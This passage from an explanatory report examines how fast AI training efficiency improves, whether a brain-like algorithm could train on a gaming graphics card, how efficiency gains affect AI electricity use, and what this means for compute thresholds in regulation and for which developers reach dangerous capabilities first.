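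The gains also overlapped. Together, the tested changes made the modern Transformer 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older kind of network it replaced. Multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7. Gundlach and colleagues then added rough published figures for changes they hadn't tested: a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, 3 for better data, and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying these by 7.9 gives a total gain of about 76-fold, nearly 300 times smaller than the published 22,000-fold.

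To see whether the missing gains appear at larger scales, the team trained whole families of models of different sizes. There was a modern Transformer, a "retro" one with several parts returned to their early versions, and an LSTM. All the models were tiny. The largest had 29 million parameters, about a thousandth as many as Qwen 3 32B, and the final experiments took three days on eight GPUs. For each family they fitted a curve:

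L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

L is the loss, C is the training compute, and 1.9 is the part of the loss that no amount of training can remove. A and α differ between families. A higher α means extra compute helps more. α was 0.093 for the modern Transformer, 0.089 for the retro one and 0.067 for the LSTM.

The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale because its curve is steeper. Setting the two losses equal shows that the advantage is proportional to C^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about C^0.39, where C is the Transformer's compute. Every tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the advantage by about 2.4. In the experiments, the advantage rose from 7.9-fold at a high loss to 29-fold at a lower one. The two Transformers' curves have almost the same slope, so the parts added since 2017 seem to give the same small benefit at any size.

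A second innovation, the Chinchilla scaling law, also helps mainly at large scale. Until 2022, many developers followed the "Kaplan" scaling law, under which most extra compute went to bigger models and relatively little to more data. The Chinchilla law corrected the balance by shifting more of the compute to data. The earlier mistake had wasted little compute in small training runs, but the waste grew with the size of the run.

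Extending the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the level Gundlach and colleagues use for 2023, gives a total gain of 3,360-fold. The move from LSTMs to Transformers contributes a factor of 352, the Chinchilla correction 3.7, and everything else about 2.6. Because these gains multiply, their shares should be compared by their logarithms. The first two, which both depend on scale, then account for 88% of the total. The published gain of 22,000-fold is 6.5 times larger than this total, and the difference remains unexplained.

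If this is right, the headline rates describe what the largest developers gained, and small ones gained much less. At 10^16 FLOP, software may have improved only about 20-fold in a decade, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law would deliver. Two innovations, each adopted once, would also have looked like years of steady progress, because the gains from them grew as developers scaled up.

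That matters for the table above because a future developer starts from today's methods, not from an LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues use a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts models to show how much the starting point matters. The series becomes 63% more efficient every year relative to LSTMs, but it is always twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers, so its yearly improvement over them is zero.

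Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* works out what this means for a limit on training, using an earlier version of the results. The efficiency gain up to 2025 was 21,400-fold with growing compute, but only 155-fold with compute held at 10^18 FLOP. When compute is held fixed, the amount needed to reach a given loss halves every 13 months instead of every 7, so a 100-fold reduction takes about seven years. Most of the 155-fold gain came from the switch to Transformers, a one-time change.

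The evidence is thin, though. In the Epoch AI newsletter, Ho objects that the earlier version drew conclusions about training runs of 10^23 FLOP from runs of at most 10^18. The total also depends heavily on the difference between the Transformer's and LSTM's slopes. When Gundlach and colleagues changed that difference by 25% either way, keeping the measured results at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. They also admit that more careful tuning might have improved the LSTMs.

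*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found the biggest gains well below the frontier. Over the period studied, the compute needed for modest abilities fell by up to 8,000-fold, while improvements shared by all developers raised efficiency only 7.5-fold. Some developers needed up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same ability.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. Gundlach and colleagues compared network designs trained on the same text and scored them on how well they predicted more of it. The 8,000-fold figure comes from comparing finished models, which developers can improve by any means, including better data. Regulators should care more about the finished models.

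### Better data, and learning from other models

Steven Byrnes doubts that learning algorithms have improved very quickly. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), he estimates that, excluding the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, changes to the core algorithm since 2018 add up to less than a tenfold improvement, or about 30% a year. He warns that he is not an expert in this area.

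Some higher estimates may count the same progress twice. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about 4-fold a year. Byrnes suggests that this may include engineering work that only keeps new hardware running well. Suppose a company buys more chips, the share of their capacity it uses drops from 60% to 40%, and its engineers bring it back to 60%. That recovery could be counted as a 1.5-fold software gain even though it is already included in the growth in compute.

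As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat costs $73. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold saving might combine factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from engineering and 8 from better data. The split is a guess, but excluding hardware, it implies a 100-fold gain in seven years, or about 1.9-fold a year.

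Ho agrees that "algorithmic progress" is probably the wrong name. A tenfold gain each year would compound to a millionfold gain over the six years between GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, yet the two models have broadly similar designs. Ho thinks better data explains much of the difference, and says Beren Millidge makes the best case for this. Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) contrasts Llama 2, trained mostly on loosely filtered web pages, with Qwen3, trained on vast amounts of synthetic maths, code and exam-style questions. Ho also points out that abilities improved in the year before the newsletter without much growth in training compute. Better data explains this more easily than innovations that need ever more compute.

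Patel and Han (2026), in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, directly compared the gains from newer data and newer models. They took one published model recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models with different combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 FLOP. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Using both raised efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. At that rate, an ability that needs 10^26 FLOP today would still need 10^24 in about ten years.

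But the experiment left out several possible explanations for faster rates, including post-training, artificial data and material written by paid experts. Its training runs were also ten million times smaller than the 10^26 in that calculation.

Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models, which have room to learn from almost everything. Forethought cites research claiming that filtering helps small training runs but that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. If so, better data selection would help developers with little compute the most, unlike the Transformer, which helps those with a lot of compute more. That would weaken any reassurance from Gundlach and colleagues' work, at least for abilities that a small model can learn from good examples.

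Small developers also benefit from distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". These outputs are cleaner and more informative than ordinary web text, so training the student takes far less compute than training the teacher did. Ho describes an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the teacher's training compute.

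Researchers normally count only the compute used to train the student, so distillation appears in the figures as a large efficiency gain, even though somebody also had to train the teacher. This helps explain how catching up can be so much faster than progress at the frontier. Byrnes also thinks distillation is the main reason for the falling inference prices in the study by Gundlach and colleagues.

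A treaty that prevented anyone from training the teacher model would also prevent a student model from copying it. But if a law only places duties on the teacher's developer, the student may have many of the same abilities and still fall below the threshold.

### Would limits on compute slow the research too?

Researchers need compute to find better methods, so a limit on compute might also slow the progress that would undermine it. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) tested this idea on 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models. For each innovation, Barnett estimated the total FLOP used in the original paper's experiments and the speed of the hardware.

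Many of the innovations needed little compute. The experiments in the paper that introduced the Transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which one H100 at full speed could perform in eleven hours. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no FLOP because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, but some of these still needed a lot of hardware. For example, testing ZeRO, a method for spreading training across many chips, took the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

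Barnett also found that a strict compute limit, equal to either GPT-2's training compute or eight H100s, would have allowed about half of the innovations. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls probably won't slow it much in rival countries.

The estimates leave out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale and the secret work of companies such as OpenAI, so these discoveries took more compute than estimated. But researchers under a limit would use their compute more carefully. The compute used per innovation has also grown 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that needed almost no FLOP. If that continues, the typical innovation will take 10^24 FLOP by 2028, and a limit at that level might slow research noticeably.

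Counting innovations also treats them all as equally important. The Transformer, by far the most valuable in Gundlach and colleagues' analysis, would have been easy to discover under almost any limit. The Chinchilla correction would have been harder to discover because it took many large training runs. Gundlach and colleagues add that some ideas show their value only at scale, so researchers working under a limit could miss them.

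*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme version of this dependence. Capability rises in proportion to algorithm quality, A, until A equals training compute, T. It then stays at T², however much better the algorithms become. In this model, a limit on compute would eventually stop progress.

But the same analysis suggests that researchers under a long-term limit might turn to methods that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Barnett expects something similar. Companies that can buy more chips have had little reason to work on such methods. A limit could therefore slow progress at the frontier while encouraging research into the methods most likely to make the limit ineffective.

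This affects how strict a treaty would need to be. Forethought describes a proposed international agreement that would cap training at 10^24 FLOP and also restrict algorithmic research, partly because its authors expected efficiency to improve threefold a year. If most efficiency gains need more compute, the cap would stay effective longer without restrictions on research, which would weaken the case for them. None of this covers a wholly new learning algorithm, which could break the trend in a single step.

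### Is AI speeding up its own improvement?

All these rates come mainly from a period when people did nearly all the research. Tadepalli (2026) notes in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that AI companies now report speed-ups from using AI in their own research. But each company publishes different statistics, and it is unclear whether these are the most important ones.

Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page reports that OpenAI contributors to the Codex coding tool completed very demanding tasks on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. This is weak evidence about algorithmic efficiency, because programmers can get more done without discovering better training methods.

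If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, a yearly efficiency gain of 3 times would become 9 times. The fall from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP would then take 2.1 years instead of 4.2.

Tadepalli models whether AI-run research could keep accelerating without more chips or more human researchers. Discoveries make AI researchers more efficient, but new ones become harder to make. Each doubling of total research effort must therefore make AI researchers at least twice as efficient, or progress slows down. AI must also take over the remaining human tasks fast enough.

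Tadepalli pools several published estimates, giving the most weight to inference, which determines how many AI researchers a given set of chips can run. The pooled estimate is a gain of about 2.5-fold a year. This puts the return on each doubling at 2.1-fold, barely above what is needed for progress to keep accelerating. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of 200,000 simulations with different assumptions. The model leaves out the compute needed for training and experiments, so it can't show whether a shortage of either would stop the process. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than learning all the model's other inputs together.

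## Could a brain-like algorithm be trained on one graphics card?

Gradual improvements to today's methods may take years to bring a dangerous system within reach of a small group. A new kind of learning algorithm could do so in one step, and Steven Byrnes thinks the human brain already runs such an algorithm. Byrnes, a physicist by training and a research fellow at the non-profit Astera Institute, expects someone to eventually build brain-like AGI, an artificial general intelligence that learns by principles similar to the brain's. He estimated the hardware needed to run such a system in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, and in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) he guessed that a single gaming graphics card could train one from scratch.

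### From the cortex to a gaming PC

The argument starts with the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. It has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of neurons. Byrnes thinks the whole cortex is more or less one learning algorithm, which starts with random connections and can learn vision, language or engineering. Humans used the same algorithm to invent farming, computers and rockets, which have little to do with the life early humans evolved for. The genome's instructions for building the cortex must also be fairly simple, because the genome is small.

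Byrnes then estimates how much computation the algorithm needs. He starts from Carlsmith's count of spikes crossing synapses but prefers the lower figures of 10^14 synapses and 10^13 to 10^14 crossings a second. He allows one FLOP per crossing, where Carlsmith allows up to 100. On these numbers, 10^14 FLOP/s should be more than enough. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a high-end gaming card from 2022, performs 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s.

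Byrnes thinks the real requirement may be 100 times lower, because a programmer who understood the brain's method wouldn't have to imitate its neurons. He doesn't derive that factor, but he offers an analogy. The Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990, ran at 3 megahertz. One programmer struggled to reproduce its behaviour perfectly on a 3-gigahertz PC, a thousand times faster. Yet 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s could run the same games well enough to play.

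The card also needs enough memory for everything the system knows. Byrnes assumes that at least a tenth of the cortex stores the kind of knowledge a language model has, such as vocabulary and facts. He thinks GPT-3 would compress to about 100 gigabytes and holds perhaps 100 times as much of this knowledge as any person. A person would then hold about 1 gigabyte of it, and the whole cortex would store about 10 gigabytes. That is roughly 100 billion bits, or a thousandth of a bit per synapse. Someone who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would end up with about the same amount. An RTX 4090 could read through all 10 gigabytes 100 times a second.

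In January 2023, Byrnes therefore gave a 75% chance that one RTX 4090 would be enough to run a human-level AGI at human speed. By "human-level" he meant able to do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann, and he assumed that engineers had had about three years to make the software efficient. On the prediction site Metaculus, the median answer to a similar question was 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, about 3,000 times Byrnes's figure.

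The claim about training relies partly on the brain's low ratio of training compute to running compute. In 2025, Byrnes guessed that training a brain-like AGI would take less than a thousandth of the compute that developers used for language models in 2022. He used GPT-4 as his benchmark, at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so his guess implies less than about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, or one five-hundredth of the EU threshold.

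An RTX 4090 would need more than seven years for that at the speed given above, or about eight months at the 10^15 FLOP/s it might reach with less precise arithmetic. Byrnes expects researchers to use about ten H100s and finish in a couple of weeks. At full speed, ten H100s would take a little over three weeks, draw 7 kilowatts and cost about $14,000 to rent.

Byrnes is very pessimistic about what regulators could do, because once the method was public, tens of thousands of actors around the world could train such a system. He thinks it would help only marginally if governments knew where all the giant data centres were and what code they were running. The research that leads to the new method mostly consists of people trying out toy models and publishing the results, and he thinks regulation of that is too unlikely to be worth discussing.

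### Is one operation per synaptic event enough?

Several people who commented on the 2023 estimate think a graphics card would need far more than 10^14 operations a second to do the brain's work. One of them, an AI chip engineer, counted 68 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and assumed the chip would update every connection 1,000 times a second, which comes to 6.8 × 10^16 operations a second. Most of those updates would have no effect, though, because the average neuron fires less than once a second. The researcher known as davidad also gets about 10^17, by assuming 1,000 FLOP per synapse per second.

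Jacob Cannell accepts the figure of 10^14 spikes but doubts that a GPU could process them efficiently. A GPU reaches its advertised speed only when it multiplies full grids of numbers. The brain's connections are sparse, so the GPU would have to fill the gaps with zeros and process those too. Cannell estimates that it would have to process at least ten times as many connections, updated 100 times a second, or 10^17 FLOP/s. Fetching the strength of each connection from memory would alone take about 100 RTX 4090s for one brain-sized model.

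Byrnes replies that these calculations are based on copying the brain's wiring onto the chip, which isn't necessary. Cortical neurons work in tightly connected groups of about 100, and a programmer who knew what a group did might replace it with a few instructions.

Byrnes also compares the brain with GPT-3. If the brain's wiring saved a great deal of computation, a brain should need much less computation per thought than a language model needs per token. Byrnes assumes that a thought takes 0.3 seconds and uses a tenth of the cortex, which works out to 3 × 10^12 FLOP. GPT-3 uses about a tenth of that to process one token and learn from it. Cannell gives a higher figure for GPT-3 and considers the two roughly equal. Both comparisons are evidence against a large saving, but only if processing one token accomplishes about as much as thinking one thought, which is hard to test.

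Nobody can settle the dispute without knowing the algorithm, but Byrnes could be wrong by a large factor and still be mostly right about regulation. Twenty years at 10^14 FLOP/s is about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. If the brain's work took 100 times as many operations, training would need 6 × 10^24 FLOP, still below the EU threshold. At 1,000 times as many, it would need 6 × 10^25, above the EU threshold but below the 10^26 in the American state laws. Running the system would then take about 100 H100s instead of a gaming PC.

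### How much memory does learning need?

The memory estimate is weaker. One commenter objected that it is circular, because it treats a 2022 language model as already containing everything that human-level language requires. Another cited Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Those books alone might take up 3 gigabytes after compression.

In June 2024, Byrnes raised his upper limit from 10 gigabytes to 100. An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, so a system at the new limit would fill more than four of these cards. He kept the 75% figure anyway, partly because he had already allowed for errors of this size.

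Byrnes also conceded that he had confused what a brain knows with how much capacity it needs for learning. A learner may have to keep track of a huge number of weak guesses, nearly all of them wrong, in case evidence builds up for one. After training, developers can throw the bad guesses away and compress the rest into a smaller model. This would explain why the brain has so many more synapses than it seems to need. It also means a capacity estimate based on what an adult knows could be far too low for training.

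Byrnes believes a real AGI would have to keep learning while it works, so even a finished system might need much of that spare capacity. He thinks that the weak guesses would matter less than 1% of the time and that engineers would find ways around any memory shortage.

Cannell thinks training would take about 1,000 GPUs because it needs so much memory, not because of the arithmetic. In *Human-like Neural Nets By Catapulting*, the writer Gwern Branwen suggests a training method that would also need a lot of memory. Branwen thinks brains may learn well because they have far more adjustable connections than their data seems to require and make large, erratic changes during training. An artificial network trained this way would perform poorly until near the end of training, then find a solution that works well on new problems.

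A brain-like algorithm could use little data and relatively few FLOP in training but still need a lot of hardware. Its training would then fall below a compute threshold, but regulators might still find it through a chip registry, since 1,000 H100s cost tens of millions of dollars and draw about 700 kilowatts.

### Can researchers find the algorithm?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who wrote a reply to *Foom & Doom 1*, doubts that a simple algorithm would be quick to develop. He points out that a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, yet researchers needed many years to develop them.

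Other critics doubt that the cortex uses a fundamentally better algorithm than deep learning does. Several newer designs, such as Mamba and RWKV, perform about as well as the Transformer but no better. One commenter takes this as a sign that most progress comes from scale, and that deep learning already does roughly what the cortex does. Cannell cites studies in which activity inside language models resembles activity in the brain's language areas.

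Byrnes thinks such resemblances can mislead. In his hypothetical example, the visual cortex works like a convolutional network, which uses the same feature detectors across a whole image, but scientists know only about plain networks, which don't. They would find many similarities between a plain network and the brain, because both learn similar features from similar images. They could easily overlook the shared detectors, even though these let the brain learn from much less data.

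People learn language from far fewer words than models do. Some researchers think children make up the difference with what they see, hear and touch. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* objects that deaf and blind people often have normal fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, despite receiving much less sensory data. This makes a better learning method more plausible, though not necessarily one that uses less compute.

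The algorithm could also consist of many separate discoveries. Evolution keeps only changes that are useful at the time, so one commenter expects the brain's method to combine perhaps 20 innovations, each helpful by itself. Researchers might find a few of them, build something weak or very expensive, and then spend years looking for the rest. Another commenter replied that copying a finished design, unlike evolving one, may produce nothing that works until the last piece is in place, as when someone rebuilds a modern steam engine. Byrnes adds that half-finished versions would probably be less useful than language models, so they would attract little attention.

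Byrnes argues that such a valuable algorithm could exist even though nobody has found it. He admits that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare, but he lists a few inventions that could have come much earlier, including wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin. He also uses the example of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was still unproved in 2025 despite a $1 million prize. He argues that a proof might be short and elegant but still very hard to find.

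Cost may be another reason, since experiments on the scale of a human lifetime have only recently become affordable. One commenter put that scale at 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which cost about $200,000 in 2025, and expected the price to fall to about $30,000 within five years.

It is also hard to predict when anyone will succeed, because neuroscientists have studied the brain for many decades without finding its core algorithm. One critic sees no strong reason to expect the discovery in the next ten years. In 2025, Byrnes guessed that it would take "probably 5 to 25 years", though he says nobody really knows.

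### Would the first version need a data centre?

Byrnes expects the discovery to come from small experiments, perhaps at a start-up or university. He thinks that once the method can do something impressive that language models can't, it would need only 0 to 30 more person-years of work to reach superintelligence. By this he means AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. That work might take two years at most. Until shortly before superintelligence arrived, the method would look like one more obscure area of research, so regulators would have little warning.

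Greenblatt thinks the first versions of such an algorithm would probably be very inefficient. A system might need 1,000 times the compute a human brain uses in a lifetime to match top experts, so it would first succeed on a large cluster. He expects someone to use a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. He gives only about a 3% chance that a small team with fewer than 32 H100s will go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before a larger group has built powerful AI.

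Part of their disagreement is about imitation. Language models became useful quickly because they copy human text. Byrnes thinks brains learn differently, and points to children in Nicaragua who grew up without a grammatical language to copy and invented a sign language. In his view, a brain-like AI would have to learn from scratch, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did in chess and Go. If it could reach human level that way, it could surpass that level with little extra work.

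Greenblatt replies that developers would combine the new method with imitation to get useful results sooner. He also notes that Go programs took years to pass through the range of human ability. He estimates that even AlphaZero would need 30 to 300 times as much compute to go from a skilled human level to far beyond the best human player.

The history of language models partly supports both of them. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes argues that improvements to the core algorithm since the Transformer have been modest. He takes this as a sign that researchers soon get close to the best version of a new method. He expects even faster progress with a brain-like method, because it wouldn't depend on huge datasets and each experiment would need little compute. He admits that the comparison is not very strong evidence.

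The Transformer itself came from small experiments, but developers needed several years and much larger clusters to get from there to GPT-4.

If Greenblatt is right, the first dangerous brain-like system will probably come from a large project that regulators can see, and they will have a year or more before a version that needs little compute appears. The first system could instead come from a group they have never heard of if Byrnes is right.

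### What language models have done since

In 2025, Byrnes wrote that language models would not reach superintelligence, "not soon, not ever". He wrote that they would never, for example, found a company and grow it to $1 billion in yearly revenue without human help. He also expected them to remain ordinary research aids, like Google or programming software, and not to become independent researchers.

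As of December 2026, language models often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies, and in November AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Ordinary research aids don't do such things, so Byrnes clearly underestimated how useful language models would be in research. The prediction about companies is still open, because building a business takes years of independent work and is much harder than a day-long task.

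Byrnes's point still holds after the proof. Mathematicians had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis since 1859, so a valuable answer can stay hidden for a very long time. But AI can now help look for such answers, so they may be found sooner. A learning algorithm is harder to search for than a proof in one respect, since a computer can check a proof line by line, while researchers have to train a new algorithm to find out how well it works.

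Byrnes thought language models were unlikely to discover the new method, but added that whether they did might not matter much, because his main concern is what happens after the discovery.

The success of language models is only weak evidence about whether an algorithm that needs much less compute exists. Byrnes's case for one depends mainly on how the brain works, which progress in language models doesn't change. That progress does weaken his claim that they lack something essential to intelligence, but it has required a lot of compute. Training GPT-6 Astra took nearly 10^27 FLOP, about 50,000 times Byrnes's guess for a brain-like system.

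Their progress also makes one part of his forecast less likely. He expected a small, little-watched group to build superintelligence in a world much like that of 2025. Any brain-like algorithm would now arrive in a world that already has powerful, expensive AI, and the companies that own it could use it to search for the cheaper method themselves.

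## Do efficiency gains make AI's footprint smaller?

Efficiency gains have not made AI's footprint smaller so far. The largest AI projects use far more electricity than they did in 2019, even though AI hardware has become more efficient. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, which covers about 500 systems from 2019 to 2025, finds that the performance of the leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year while their performance per watt grew only 1.34-fold. Those rates imply that power use grew about 1.9-fold a year (2.5 divided by 1.34), close to the 2.0-fold annual trend in the power data. A company satisfied with 2019 performance could have cut its power use by about a quarter every year, but the leading companies bought more chips instead.

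In January 2019, the Summit supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory needed 13 megawatts. By March 2025, xAI's Colossus needed about 300 megawatts, 23 times as much, and had more than 50 times Summit's performance.

Power use has roughly followed spending. The hardware cost of leading systems rose 1.9-fold a year, almost as fast as their power needs. Summit drew about 65 megawatts per billion dollars of hardware, and Colossus about 43. Better chips greatly increased computation per dollar, but electricity use depended mostly on the size of the budget.

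### The footprint in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that running all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would take about 30 gigawatts. That is close to New York State's peak demand and equals the power used by 1.5 billion human brains. Epoch AI multiplied the number of chips sold by their maximum rated power, then by 2.5 to cover servers, networking and cooling. Actual use is lower, because chips don't all run at full power at once. At the sites Epoch AI tracks, average consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity.

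The largest sites are also growing quickly. In August 2024, the largest site had a power capacity of 237 megawatts, counting only computing equipment. By November 2026, the largest was Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, at about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Epoch AI finds that the record for power capacity has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, while the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months. This implies that computation per watt improved about 1.4-fold a year, again too slowly to stop power use from growing.

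The ten-month doubling may not last. It comes from only six records, and the three record-breaking sites planned for 2028 would have about half the power the trend predicts. The largest of them, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, would need about 2.7 gigawatts, including cooling. Even so, that is almost exactly the power Colossus would reach by then if its 300 megawatts doubled every year.

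Data centres, including those that do no AI work, used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's (IEA) *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. That equals a constant 55 gigawatts. Total use grew by 17% in a year, and use by AI-focused data centres grew by 50%. In its November 2026 outlook, the IEA projected that data centres would use roughly 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies, as reported in Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

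### Why efficiency can increase energy use

In 1865, the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that Britain burned more coal as its steam engines became more efficient. Efficiency made steam power cheaper, and people found so many new uses for it that the extra demand outweighed the savings. Economists call any extra use that follows an efficiency gain a rebound effect. When the rebound is large enough that total use rises, they call it the Jevons paradox.

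Whether total use rises depends on the price elasticity of demand, ε, which measures how strongly buyers respond to price. If efficiency improves by a factor of g and the price falls by the same factor, the quantity people buy grows by a factor of g^ε. Each unit now takes 1/g of the energy, so total energy use changes by a factor of:

g^ε / g = g^(ε − 1)

Energy use therefore rises if ε is above 1 (elastic demand) and falls if it is below 1 (inelastic demand). Suppose an AI company answers a million requests a day at one watt-hour each, or one megawatt-hour in total:

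| Elasticity | Requests a day after a 2-fold gain | Energy a day after a 2-fold gain | Energy a day after a 1,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 million | 0.7 MWh | 0.03 MWh |
| 1 | 2 million | 1 MWh | 1 MWh |
| 1.5 | 2.8 million | 1.4 MWh | 32 MWh |

The last column shows an efficiency gain as large as a brain-like method might bring. An elasticity of 0.5 would shrink the footprint to about a thirtieth of its current size, while an elasticity of 1.5 would make it about thirty times larger. Demand is unlikely to keep the same elasticity through such a large fall in price, so the past few years are a poor guide to what would happen.

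The calculation also assumes that buyers get the full saving. More efficient chips may not deliver it, because five years of electricity for an H100 costs only about a tenth as much as the chip. If a new chip cost the same and did the same work on half the electricity, the total cost would fall by less than 5%. Demand would need an elasticity of about 15 for that price cut to cancel the energy saving. By contrast, software that halves the operations needed for each request halves the cost of both chips and electricity.

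Energy-efficient chips can still lead to more computation where electricity is scarce. A company that can't get a larger grid connection can use more efficient chips to run more computation on the one it has, so the site's power use stays at the limit. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) describes power grids, not AI chips, as the real bottleneck.

Demand for AI has grown fast enough to outweigh the savings. The IEA says the energy used for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, while AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025. Together, these figures imply at least 15 times as much work, measured in tasks of fixed difficulty, though this is a rough calculation because the same data centres also train models. Major AI providers reported only about three times as many users. Much of the remaining growth probably came from harder tasks,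 such as reasoning, making videos and running agents, which can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer.

None of this proves that efficiency caused the growth, because AI models also became more useful and investors put in far more money. Electricity use might have risen even without efficiency gains. A rebound is most plausible for energy-intensive uses, because a task that takes a thousand times the energy of a text answer would have been too expensive for most people a few years earlier.

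The rebound could weaken if people ran out of uses for more computation. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives the example of an app that only has to recognise a fixed list of voice commands. Once it recognises them reliably, a better model adds nothing. General-purpose AI seems far from that point, though. Companies already own enough chips to draw tens of gigawatts. If a much more efficient method appeared tomorrow and ran on those chips, companies would still have a strong reason to keep them running, because most of the cost is in buying them.

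### Who reaches a new capability first?

Pilz and colleagues study how efficiency gains affect developers with different budgets. A developer spends an investment, i, which buys a certain number of operations at current chip prices. Those operations produce a model with performance p, which depends on the quality of the software. Combining the two steps gives:

p = f(i)

Here f stands for the chips and software available at the time, and it improves every year. As it improves, reaching a given performance costs less, so more developers can afford it (the access effect). A given budget also buys higher performance, including for the richest developers (the performance effect).

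In their example, a large developer, a smaller company and an individual all benefit from the same improvements. Suppose their budgets are $1 billion, $10 million and $100,000. A dangerous capability costs $10 billion to train today, and the cost falls tenfold every year:

| Year | Cost of the capability | Who can afford it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 billion | Nobody |
| 1 | $1 billion | The large developer |
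| 3 | $10 million | The smaller company too |
| 5 | $100,000 | The individual too |

As the cost of the capability falls, it comes within the large developer's budget first. By year 5, when the individual can afford it too, the large developer can afford a training run 10,000 times as big as the capability requires. Efficiency has made the old capability widely available, but the large developer still has its advantage.

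The lead depends on how much larger the leader's budget is and how fast costs fall. A developer with 100 times another's budget is two years ahead if costs fall tenfold a year and a little over four years ahead if they fall threefold, so faster progress gives everyone less time to prepare.

Costs have fallen like this before. Pilz and colleagues report that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. But leading developers kept spending more, from at least $4.6 million to train GPT-3 in 2020 to a reported cost of up to $100 million for GPT-4 in 2023. Larger budgets extend their lead, as do the unpublished methods and custom chips that large developers keep for themselves.

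A developer can also lose its lead suddenly. If it publishes a model's parameters, or a spy steals them, other people get the capability without paying to train it. Some dangerous systems may never need a large developer at all. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took, and Pilz and colleagues think similar tools could help people make biological weapons.

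A brain-like algorithm could also change which developer is ahead. The example assumes that every developer's methods are equally efficient. A group with a hundredth of the leader's budget and a secret method 1,000 times as efficient would have ten times the leader's effective compute. The larger the efficiency gain from a single discovery, the less reliably budget predicts who will be first. Byrnes, who expects the new method to come from small experiments, adds in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* that its discoverers might try to reach human level on the machines they already had before adapting it to run across a huge cluster.

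### How governments could use the lead

If the largest developers reach a dangerous capability first, governments have some time before it spreads, but they can use that time only if someone notices the capability. Developers don't always discover what a model can do before they release it, and each month of delay leaves governments less time. Pilz and colleagues therefore want governments to make developers test thoroughly for dangerous capabilities and share the results with officials.

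The next step depends on the danger. If a model can find security holes in software, its developer can use it to find and fix them before weaker models can exploit them. If it can help design a pathogen, a government can make the pathogen harder to produce, for example by requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders, or by controlling laboratory equipment. These measures don't depend on who trained the model or how much compute it took, so they would still work after the capability had spread.

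Governments can also try to make the lead last longer. Developers can keep a model's parameters private and give access only to approved researchers. Cloud companies can check who their large customers are and shut down models that are causing harm. If no defence is good enough, the leading developers could agree to pause. A pause works best while only a few developers can build the dangerous system, and efficiency gains keep increasing that number. Pilz and colleagues think a long pause might require worldwide coordination and strict oversight of compute, and could still fail.

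### Does it matter that the leaders are further ahead?

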